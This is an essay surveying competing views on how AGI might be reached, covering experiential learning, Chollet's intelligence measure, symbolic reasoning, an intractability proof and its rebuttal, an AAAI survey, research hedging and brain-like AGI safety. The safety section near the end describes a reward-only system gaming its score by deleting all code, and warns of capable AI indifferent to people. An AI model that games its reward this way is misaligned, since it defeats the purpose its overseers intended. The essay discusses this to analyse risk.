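In April 2025 Silver, who played a central role in building AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, published a paper announcing an "Era of Experience". They argue that training on human data has greatly advanced AI but can't take it beyond what people already know. A system that had learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago, they say, might explain a physical problem by the spirits in things, and no amount of practice at imitating those people would lead it to Newton's physics. It would have to make predictions, act on them and find out that they were wrong.

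Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one long stream of their own interaction, whereas a chatbot usually treats each conversation as a separate episode. Such an agent might follow a person's health through a wearable device for months or years, try out advice, and adapt to what happens. They also want the reward to be grounded, meaning that it comes from the environment. If a human rater scores a cake recipe by reading it, the model learns to write recipes that look good to raters. A grounded reward would come from people who have eaten the cake. In the health example, the reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, with the user saying which of these matter.

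The agent also needs a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes this model as central to the proposal. LeCun agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents need world models, but he has long advised researchers to plan with a world model and keep reinforcement learning to a minimum, because trial and error takes so many trials.

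The number of trials is the main difficulty for Silver and Sutton too. Their best evidence comes from areas with quick and certain feedback. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more, with a proof checker checking every attempt. A health agent can't try 100 million regimens on one person, and if the person sleeps better in June, the agent can't easily tell whether its advice or the weather was responsible. A good world model would reduce the number of real trials, but the agent needs data to learn that model too. AlphaProof's use of human proofs is also slightly at odds with Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge tends to end badly.

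It's hard to say that the industry neglects all of this. Labs use reinforcement learning heavily, and OpenAI built training environments that include the interruptions and messy code of real work. But the labs have not released a model that keeps changing its weights as it works. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, regards continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces and points out that people have no separate learning mode. According to The Decoder, he also thinks that fundamental research of this kind is no longer possible at a company as commercialised as OpenAI. Tworek has inside knowledge, but he has also left to found a company that will do such research, as Silver has. Both have to persuade investors that the large labs are missing something.

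### Efficiency at acquiring new skills

Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, objects to the way the field measures progress. A test score shows how skilled a system is, but a developer can buy skill with training data. Imagine two chess programs of equal strength, one of which has played thirty million games and the other three hundred. A tournament between them would end in a tie, although the program with three hundred games is plainly the better learner. Chollet thinks that this difference is what the word "intelligence" should refer to. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper from 2019, he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Without the weighting and other details, his formula amounts to:

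$$\text{intelligence} \;\approx\; \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Prior knowledge is the task-relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples don't contain. If a system only answers questions it has seen before, the difficulty is zero, so its intelligence by this measure is also zero, however many questions it gets right.

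Language models are hard to place on this scale. A model may learn a new task from two examples in its instructions, which looks very efficient, but only after pretraining on more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Chollet's simplified formula adds prior knowledge and experience together, so it does not matter which of the two the text counts as. The result depends on how much of the text is relevant to the new task, and nobody can measure that across trillions of tokens. Chollet therefore designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require little beyond what a young child knows, such as counting and the idea of an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

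Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes deep-learning models as big curves fitted to large datasets, and says that they struggle to adapt to novelty. A fitted curve is good at filling in between known examples, but it is a poor way to store an exact procedure, such as one for sorting lists of any length. He proposes adding a search through small programs, with a neural network suggesting which to try first, so that the system can put together a new procedure for a new problem.

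Anyone who accepts OpenAI's definition of AGI can dismiss much of this, because a lab that can afford to make training data for every occupation doesn't need an efficient learner. How much efficient learning matters in practice depends on how much of the world's work is new to the system doing it, and on how much it costs to make training data for that work.

### Symbols

Marcus, a psychologist, has argued longest that neural networks need help from a different tradition. At the end of 2017 Marcus, in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns and concluded that deep learning needs other techniques to supplement it if it is to reach AGI. He asks the reader to suppose that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this can at once say whether they have a schmister, or whether their best friend does. In symbols the definition is a rule:

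$$\text{schmister}(x, y) \;\text{ if }\; \text{sister}(x, y) \;\text{ and }\; 10 < \text{age}(x) < 21$$

The letters x and y are variables, and the rule holds for any two people, including people the learner has never met. Marcus thinks human thought has such "algebra-like variables". He cites his own experiment, in which seven-month-old infants learned an abstract rule in two minutes from a few unlabelled examples. He wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

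He also thought the networks' learning was shallow. A DeepMind system had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, and admirers said it had discovered that tunnelling through the wall was the best tactic. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor, which failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent.

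These weaknesses were real, but the forecast that went with them was wrong. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and quoted Chollet's remark of December 2017 that it had already reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. GPT-3 appeared within three years. In almost exactly the schmister test, its developers gave it invented words with definitions and asked it to use them in sentences, and it generally could. The ability came with a transformer, more text and more compute, without added symbolic components, which counts as evidence for the incremental view.

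There is still a case for symbols, based more on guarantees than on ability. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), distinguishes plausible reasoning from formal reasoning. Language models do the plausible kind, often impressively, but with no guarantee that a given step is valid. Formal solvers follow rules of logic, so their conclusions must be true if the premises are, and engineers use them to verify chips and communications protocols. The panel wants research that combines the two, especially for autonomous AI in settings where mistakes are dangerous.

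Industry has begun to combine neural networks with symbolic systems. AlphaProof pairs a neural network with a proof checker, and language models routinely write and run computer programs. The labs already do what Marcus asked for if it is enough for a network to use symbolic tools, as a person uses a calculator. If the network needs built-in machinery for variables, they mostly don't, and Sutton's history of AI suggests that such built-in structure is usually outperformed in the end.

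### The age of research

Sutskever, who worked on scaling GPT-3, gives the vaguest version of the five. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". He thinks research is now returning, with much bigger computers. Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk way to spend money, since more compute and data gave a better model, whereas a research project may give nothing. He thinks it also led everyone to do the same thing, so there are now more companies than ideas.

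Sutskever's evidence is a mismatch between test scores and usefulness. A model can do very well on hard programming tests, yet introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, then bring back the first when it fixes the second. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first, only more so. This is close to Chollet's complaint that enough training can produce skill without the ability to generalise, but Sutskever offers no formula and no particular remedy. He told Patel that he had ideas about what makes people generalise so well, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Outsiders therefore can't judge those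 ideas, but they can test his diagnosis, which implies that models will keep doing better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

He also argued that good research doesn't need the largest computers. The 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom was trained on two graphics processors, and the first transformers on 8 to 64. If good research is still possible at that scale, money isn't the main obstacle to new ideas, and a large lab could pursue several of them for a small part of its budget.

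Whether labs neglect such ideas is harder to establish than the complaints suggest. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, wrote that focused work on AGI had attracted little funding or promotion, even though DeepMind and others nominally pursued it. Voss has his own AI company, with a different approach to sell. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom TechSpot quotes, has no such product, and he thought the vast investment in scaling was misplaced because there was no comparable effort to understand the systems. But large companies have funded some alternatives. LeCun developed JEPA while he was at Meta, and Silver spent more than a decade at DeepMind working on learning from experience. The complaint is fairer if it is that labs give such ideas too small a share of their money and too low a priority.

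### A claimed proof that learning cannot reach human level

LeCun, Silver, Sutton, Chollet, Marcus and Sutskever all assume that some method would work. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no method of learning from data can produce human-like AI in practice. The proof relies on the computer-science concept of tractability. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise it is intractable, and large cases quickly become impractical to solve.

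They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, under very favourable conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and the ways in which people behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard is low:

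$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours suit a situation, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her probability of finding such a program only has to meet the same condition.

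The proof connects this task to another one, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable by a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits x with a single-bit answer y. The examples come with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.

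Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the "situation" and y as the "behaviour", and test the program it returned on fresh examples. After enough repetitions, if the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a good short program must exist, and if none did, almost certainly no such program exists. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no such method, and that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" for a human mind. They also apply the result to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception.

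Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof has a gap because 𝒟 changes its meaning partway through. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those examples. If the method has to work on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it then shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

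Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that computers can already learn. Its mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that no computer can learn to classify them. Neural networks have done so since 2012. This success might not refute the argument, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with size, and ImageNet is only one collection. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids that objection. The same argument would make it intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is easy at any size.

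The proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hopeless because puzzles of its general type can be. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images are full of edges and objects. A network can exploit such structure if its design suits it, as convolution suits images. One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out nearly any algorithm, including ones whose output nobody can predict without a secret key. But people do this with pen and paper, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include their intermediate steps. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he notes that nobody has proved that either.

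His 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either something exceedingly unlikely happened here, or P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is unproven and widely doubted. This is evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' broad claim, but it gives companies little reason to expect general intelligence soon, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. Their proof also gives little support to people who want new ideas, because it covers every learning method. If it held, it would rule out JEPA and agents that learn from experience as well as bigger language models.

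### What AI researchers told the AAAI in 2025

Defenders of the neglect thesis often cite the survey that AAAI ran for its panel's report. According to AAAI, 67 percent of the 475 respondents were affiliated mainly with academia and 19 percent with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The table combines the report's figures on reasoning with figures that the press and online commentators took from its chapter on AGI.

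| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would scaling up current AI approaches yield AGI? | unlikely or very unlikely | 76% |
| How much of a system must be symbolic for human-level reasoning? | at least half | 61.8% |
| Which should have priority? | AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit | 77% |
| | pursuing AGI directly | 23% |
| Should AGI research pause until safety mechanisms exist? | no | 70% |
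| Should the public control AGI that private companies develop? | yes | 82% |

The 76 percent is a large majority of a group that may not represent the field. Respondents chose to take part, and the AAAI's community includes many people whose careers lie in logic, planning and other methods that deep learning has displaced. They may know deep learning's limits better than most, or may have more reason to hope it is limited. Researchers at frontier labs, who had seen the newest results, probably made up a small part of the sample. Fortune wrote that a majority of academics in the field appeared to back LeCun, but a sample of this kind can't support that conclusion.

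The survey's phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" might mean only larger pretraining runs, or it might include reinforcement learning, tools and other methods labs were using. TechSpot paraphrased it narrowly, as adding computing power and data to current models. Brockman could agree that scaling in this narrow sense is not enough and still expect OpenAI to reach AGI, because it also changes its training methods. The survey therefore doesn't separate people who expect the labs' steady refinements to be enough from people who think the labs are on the wrong path.

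The result on symbols rests on fewer people, because only slightly over 55 percent of respondents, about 260, took the questions on reasoning. If the 61.8 percent refers to them, it represents about 160 people, a third of the whole sample. Respondents also had to choose a minimum share of symbolic techniques, but the question didn't define how to measure it. A language model that calls a proof checker might be 1 percent symbolic by computing time or half symbolic by number of components. Of the people who answered, 37 percent chose a half, 24.8 percent chose three-quarters or more, and 38.2 percent thought a quarter or less would be enough. In the same part of the survey, only 23.7 percent thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the 61.8 percent result as a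 strong consensus about symbolic intelligence, which seems overstated.

The question about priorities made respondents choose between an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and the direct pursuit of AGI. Respondents who wanted both had to pick one, and few people would openly vote against an acceptable level of risk. The 77 percent support for the balance is therefore weak evidence that researchers reject AGI as a goal, and the 70 percent opposition to a pause suggests that they don't.

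The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length before they answer were only months old. No one seems to have asked a comparable group the same question since then, so nobody knows how many of the 475 respondents would give the same answer after the results of 2026.

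## The view that the required techniques are unknown and research should be hedged

Brockman thinks that OpenAI's existing methods lead to AGI, and LeCun thinks he knows what they lack. A third position is that nobody can know yet what AGI requires, so funders should hedge by spreading research over several approaches, chosen so that some succeed whichever techniques prove necessary. One version builds on both deep learning and computational neuroscience, which studies the brain through mathematical models of what its circuits compute.

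### Why build on both

Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can check a list of required techniques against a working example. But deep learning is the one method that has kept improving across many kinds of task as researchers gave it more compute. The brain is also a guide because it is, as the California research foundation Astera (2025) puts it, "the only generalized intelligence in existence". Proponents of hedging therefore argue that research should build on both.

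Brockman would reject the premise that the required techniques are unknown. If GPT-6 Astra is AGI, as he believes, deep learning was enough and the hedge is unnecessary. The premise still holds under Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires invention on Einstein's scale.

The human brain proves that about 20 watts of power and a modest amount of experience can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show which of the brain's features are responsible. Much of a neuron's chemistry keeps the cell alive and may have nothing to do with thought. Studying brains may not be the quickest way to find the features that matter, and researchers disagree about how much brain-inspired methods have contributed to AI so far.

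Even if both sources are promising, spreading money over them helps only if they are likely to fail for different reasons.

### When a second approach adds anything

Suppose that approach A, the steady improvement of deep learning, leads to AGI with probability 0.60, and that approach B, based on the brain, does so with probability 0.15. The numbers are invented. If the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34, so backing both succeeds with probability 0.66. If B can succeed only where A does, backing both gives 0.60, the same as A alone. In general:

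$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ succeeds} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

| How the approaches are related | Chance that B succeeds if A fails | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| B succeeds only where A does | 0 | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| B succeeds only where A fails | 0.375 | 0.75 |

B has the same overall chance of success in every row, but its value as a hedge ranges from 0 to 0.15. A funder who wants a hedge should look for the approach most likely to work if deep learning fails, even if another approach is more likely to work overall.

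Hedging also takes money and people away from A, which could lower A's probability of success. In the independent case, that probability could fall from 0.60 to about 0.53 before backing both became worse than backing A alone. If B can succeed only where A does, any fall makes backing both worse.

The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a lab would lose by diverting compute to other work. With loss proportional to compute to the power −0.05, moving 5 percent of training compute would raise a model's loss by about a quarter of one percent, and moving half would raise it by about 3.5 percent. If training compute grows fourfold per year, as it has over the past decade, a 5 percent cut delays a lab by about two weeks and a 50 percent cut by six months. A two-week delay is minor, but a six-month delay could lose a company many of its customers. The calculation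 leaves out researchers' time, which may be scarcer than compute.

### Which case fits NeuroAI

NeuroAI research uses neuroscience to design AI and AI to explain the brain. Much of it adds to deep learning instead of competing with it. One aim of the *2nd International Workshop on Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro*, which meets in Montreal in February 2027, is to use features of the brain's cortex to improve multimodal systems, including transformers. Examples include the balance between neurons that excite their neighbours and neurons that inhibit them, and sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Another topic is how brains adapt to context, because foundation models (large models, pretrained on broad data, that serve many uses) increasingly need to keep learning after release.

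The Biological Computing Co. (2026), a San Francisco startup, goes further and uses living neurons. It encodes images and video as signals to the cells, decodes their activity, and feeds the result into existing AI models through small added modules. The company says its technology strengthens existing architectures "rather than replacing them", though it also looks for designs beyond the transformer. Its launch announcement includes no measurements of how much the neurons help.

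Whether these projects belong in the table's first row depends on how A could fail. There are at least three possibilities: ordinary improvement of foundation models may be enough for AGI, foundation models may be necessary but lack some component, or they may be a dead end. A brain-derived addition is redundant in the first case and useless in the last, but in the second it might supply the missing component. If the three cases have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, an addition with a one-in-five chance of supplying the component would raise the overall chance of AGI by 0.05, nearly as much as the independent approach B.

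NeuroAI built on deep learning can hedge against the failure of scaling, but not against the failure of deep learning itself. Few of the alternatives would hedge against deep learning's failure either. LeCun's JEPA and Silver's experience-driven agents also consist of neural networks trained by adjusting weights. They could succeed where language models fail, but a limit on all such networks would apply to them too.

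### Hassabis's hedge inside one lab

Hassabis thinks foundation models are probably necessary but incomplete. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that the missing breakthroughs might provide continual learning, better long-term planning, and a memory that, like the brain's, stores only what is important. He pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing programs had already learned new things on top of what they knew, but that games are much easier than the real world. He considered it an open question whether that kind of learning could be combined with foundation models.

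In Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, a transcript of his conversation with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, Hassabis says that about half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that his "betting" is that AGI will need both. Outsiders can't easily check the split, partly because the two halves overlap. He told Kantrowitz that scaling up also involves innovation, so an improvement to pretraining could count in either half.

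Large companies also have a reason to reduce the variety of their research. In another interview, Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis credits part of Google's progress to pooling its compute to build the biggest models, instead of having two or three versions around the company. That makes sense for scaling, but separate teams with separate models might have tried different designs. He also estimates that Google's labs produced about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI over some fifteen years, and says he would back them to find any that are still missing. He is judging his own company's record, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a large lab can do exploratory research, on methods not yet known to be competitive, for a long time.

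Whether exploratory work keeps its share at Google DeepMind depends on who runs the lab. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over daily operations to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over operations, including the development of Google's flagship Gemini models (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division*, 2026). The restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a senior AI engineer, to OpenAI. These changes don't prove that exploratory work lost its share, but a late flagship model gives managers a reason to move people away from projects that may not produce results for years.

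### What shorter timelines do to a hedge

Hassabis's estimates of when AGI will arrive have also changed quickly. The table draws on Kantrowitz, Tom's Guide, 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

| When he spoke | His estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
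| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 |
| June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Between January and October, the latest date in Hassabis's range for AGI became about seven years earlier. The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about the exact sequence, but the direction is clear. Marcus sides with the January estimate, for the reasons Hassabis gave at the time, and expects no AGI this decade. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments and economists to take the technology seriously. His public estimates are therefore partly advocacy, which makes them less useful as forecasts.

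In April he still counted continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems. If AGI requires solving them and is two or three years away, researchers must find solutions very soon and get them working in the largest models almost immediately. A lab that believes this has little use for a ten-year project and would favour ideas it can add to its existing models.

Slow research is most valuable if fast research stalls, so a funder who thinks Hassabis may be wrong has reason to support it. A forecast of AGI by 2029 makes a ten-year programme pointless only if the funder is very confident in the forecast.

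### Astera's two programmes

Astera has committed to research on roughly that timescale. Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the organisation behind the Stellar payment network, started Astera in 2020. Its AGI research programme, Obelisk, began with the hypothesis that natural intelligence uses computational principles that current AI lacks. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists three research questions.

One question is continual learning, or how an agent keeps adapting to a changing environment and takes in new information. Another is how an agent connects a reward with the actions that earned it when rewards are rare and chance plays a large part, a problem that Silver and Sutton's health agent also has. The remaining question is how higher-level planning arises.

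Astera tests its ideas on reinforcement-learning tasks that people do much better than the best AI does. The team doesn't have to raise money, make a profit or publish, and it has its own compute. This lets researchers work on a problem for years without results, but it also leaves outsiders without the usual signs for telling slow success from failure.

In February 2026 Dileep George left Google DeepMind to run Astera's AGI division. He had earlier worked at Vicarious, whose researchers showed how easily small changes defeated a program that played Breakout. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, expects the scaling of transformers to keep producing remarkable results. But he worries that concentrating on it could trap the field in a "local minimum", a design that no small change improves even though a very different one would be much better.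 George's colleague Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, leads work on world models that represent events at several levels of detail so that a system can plan far ahead.

The neuroscience half began in December 2025, when Doris Tsao, known for working out how the brain represents faces and objects, joined as chief scientist. Her programme starts from the hypothesis that the brain represents the world using basic units and rules for combining them, as a language does. Researchers will first record many neurons across a wide variety of sights and behaviours to try to identify the units. They will then stimulate neurons in patterns that the proposed rules predict and check whether the brain's representation changes as expected. This is a stronger test than recording alone, because a wrong theory can fit recordings by accident but is much less likely to predict the effect of a new pattern.

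Astera wants findings from the brain to suggest AI designs, and obstacles in AI to suggest experiments on the brain. It hedges within one research programme by managing both sources of ideas together, so an AI researcher can ask for an experiment that no university group has a reason to run. However, the parts depend on each other, which weakens the hedge. If Tsao's hypothesis is wrong, George's team loses some of its best guidance, although it can still draw on other neuroscience and on machine learning.

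Astera promised more than $600 million over a decade for Tsao's programme. In February, McCaleb described a commitment of more than $1 billion over the coming decade but did not make clear whether it included the earlier sum.

### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes is a neolab, a startup that puts long-term AI research ahead of near-term products. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith in late 2025. According to Mint, the name refers to the cues that future AI should take from nature. In January it had 11 employees, including an 18-year-old high-school student, and it preferred hiring newcomers over famous researchers. TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes the company's approach as "brain-inspired but not brain-constrained". The founders treat the brain as evidence that a better way of learning exists, but they don't intend to copy its circuits.

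The company wants to reduce the amount of data that learning takes. In The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, it estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. The lower figure is plausible if data means words. Someone who heard and read 20,000 words a day would have taken in about 150 million words by the age of twenty. That is about 1/7,000 of the text used to train Chinchilla in 2022, and newer models train on more. But if visual data counts too, most of the advantage disappears under LeCun's estimate of how much a four-year-old has taken in.

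The founders were ready to change fundamental parts of deep learning, including loss functions and possibly gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The Mainstream's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M to rethink how AI models learn* quotes Smith on how differently the brain learns from transformers trained with gradient descent. A lab that succeeded without gradient descent would be a rare hedge against a limit shared by all of today's networks.

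By October 2026 the company was describing a more conventional plan. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had raised $1 billion and still had no product. Asher Spector said its basic thesis was that demand for AI would outpace the supply of chips and data, and that getting 10 percent more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. The company's programmers are also building a substitute for the code that controls Nvidia's graphics processors, and Nvidia is one of its investors. Flapping Airplanes plans to eventually sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies.

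That plan makes the most money if mainstream AI keeps growing. If deep learning stalled, demand for faster chips would fall, and the company's revenue would fall with the rest of the industry's. Its work on learning from less data may still be a hedge, but the chip software looks like another bet on the approach the company set out to challenge. A company that has to repay investors can drift in this direction without anyone deciding to give up the original research. Astera faces less of this pressure because it doesn't need revenue.

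### Are the hedges large enough, and do they fail separately?

One objection is that these efforts are too small to matter. McCaleb's $1 billion over ten years gives Astera about $100 million a year. American AI startups raised about 2,000 times as much in 2025, $222 billion, according to figures from the research firm PitchBook quoted in Mint.

Supporters can reply that a new idea is cheap to test before anyone scales it up, as Sutskever's examples of breakthroughs on small computers suggest, and that companies with money will copy anything good a small lab finds. This assumes that a good idea shows its worth at small scale. Language models didn't look like a route to general intelligence until someone spent a great deal on them, and a brain-based method might also need an expensive trial that no small lab can pay for. A hedge would then need money to scale up the best candidate as well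 as to run many small experiments.

Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital has a related complaint. He told Mint that the vast majority of neolabs will produce something only incrementally better than the alternatives, which he thinks makes them irrelevant. He is probably right about most of them, but the hedge works if even one lab succeeds. If twenty labs each have an independent 2 percent chance of finding a necessary idea, the chance that at least one does is 33 percent.

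This calculation assumes that the twenty attempts are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 2 percent. Neolabs compete for money from many of the same investors, and a fall in enthusiasm for AI would hurt all of them at once. Many train neural networks on the same kind of chip. They also lose people to the companies they are supposed to be an alternative to. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup co-founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost two of its founders to OpenAI in January 2026, after another had gone to Meta.

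Nobody can measure in advance how independent research bets are, so a funder has to ask what would make each one fail. Astera could fail because nobody can extract a usable principle from brain recordings, while a company like OpenAI could fail because some ability doesn't emerge from its training, however much it spends. Two startups that each hope to improve the transformer could fail for much the same reasons, so funding both adds little protection.

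### Hedging safety research

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Research Fellow at Astera, extends the argument to safety. If nobody knows which techniques will produce AGI, nobody knows which safeguards it will need. Christiano argued in 2016 that researchers should prepare for AGI built from known methods, because it might arrive before anyone had a new insight. Byrnes applies similar reasoning to "brain-like AGI", a system that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain, whether its makers copied them from the brain or discovered them independently.

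In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. It learns to predict the world, plans with those predictions, and has a reward function that rates outcomes as good (such as eating when hungry) or bad (such as pain). He says the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch, while the reward function sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has equipped with specific drives. He thinks even compassion and the desire for justice ultimately come from these regions.

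A programmer who built such a system would have to write its reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows what the right one is. Byrnes uses MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, as an example. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would never start to pursue justice, because nothing in the algorithm produces such an aim by itself. A reward chosen without enough care would probably produce a capable system that is indifferent to people.

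Byrnes doesn't expect the safeguards for language models to work for systems that learn only from reward. Language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, which helps them interpret instructions the way people mean them. A coding assistant asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will usually not delete all the code. A system that learned only from reward lacks that background, and if it were scored on removing leaks, an empty file would earn a perfect score. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for language models too, so the contrast is less sharp than it used to be, and some of what Byrnes fears may apply to systems already in use.

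He also doesn't think interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, would be enough. A brain-like system would have millions of unlabelled concepts, some of them hard to put into words, like the habits that make a salesperson persuasive. It would also keep learning, so an inspection would soon be out of date. A company that repeatedly paused its system to inspect it could lose to a competitor that didn't.

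Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come earlier or later than that. With so wide a range, there is a case for starting research now even if brain-like AGI isn't the most likely kind. If nobody has begun designing its reward function, that work could take longer than building the system.

### More routes to a dangerous technology

Byrnes's work also supports the most serious objection to hedging research on AGI itself. A hedge is meant to make AGI more likely, so if AGI is dangerous and nobody can yet control it, funding a second route adds to the danger. Byrnes regards brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for and doesn't recommend building it. He wants researchers to work out how to give such a system good motives before they work out exactly how the cortex learns. Astera funds both his research and George's, which aims to build a system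 that learns as people do.

Astera's *AGI Program* argues that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others, and that finding out that a brain-like system is much safer or much more dangerous than the alternatives could steer the whole field. Astera therefore promises to consider the safety implications before it releases code or results. McCaleb also hopes that brain-based systems will be more naturally aligned with how people think and perceive.

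On Byrnes's account, that hope is mistaken because people's wants come from the reward function, not the cortex. A machine could learn the way the cortex does and still want nothing that people want. The promise of caution is also in tension with McCaleb's view that open, distributed work serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". Experiments that would reveal whether a brain-like system is safe would also teach people a good deal about how to build one.

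In the worked example, independent approach B raises the probability of AGI from 0.60 to 0.66. The extra 0.06 is the whole benefit of the hedge to someone who wants AGI as soon as possible, but an added risk to someone who thinks AGI would probably end badly. Astera's reply works for the second person only if its research also makes AGI safer in the 0.60 of cases where deep learning succeeds without help from the brain.

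## The view that general intelligence is the wrong goal

Brockman, LeCun and McCaleb disagree about how to reach human-level AI, but all three want the field to get there. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to stop using AGI as its "north-star goal", a single aim that guides all its work, because they think pursuing it worsens existing problems in AI research. They don't claim that AGI is impossible, and they decline to define it. The sixteen researchers, who come from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google, presented their position paper in 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

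### Six traps

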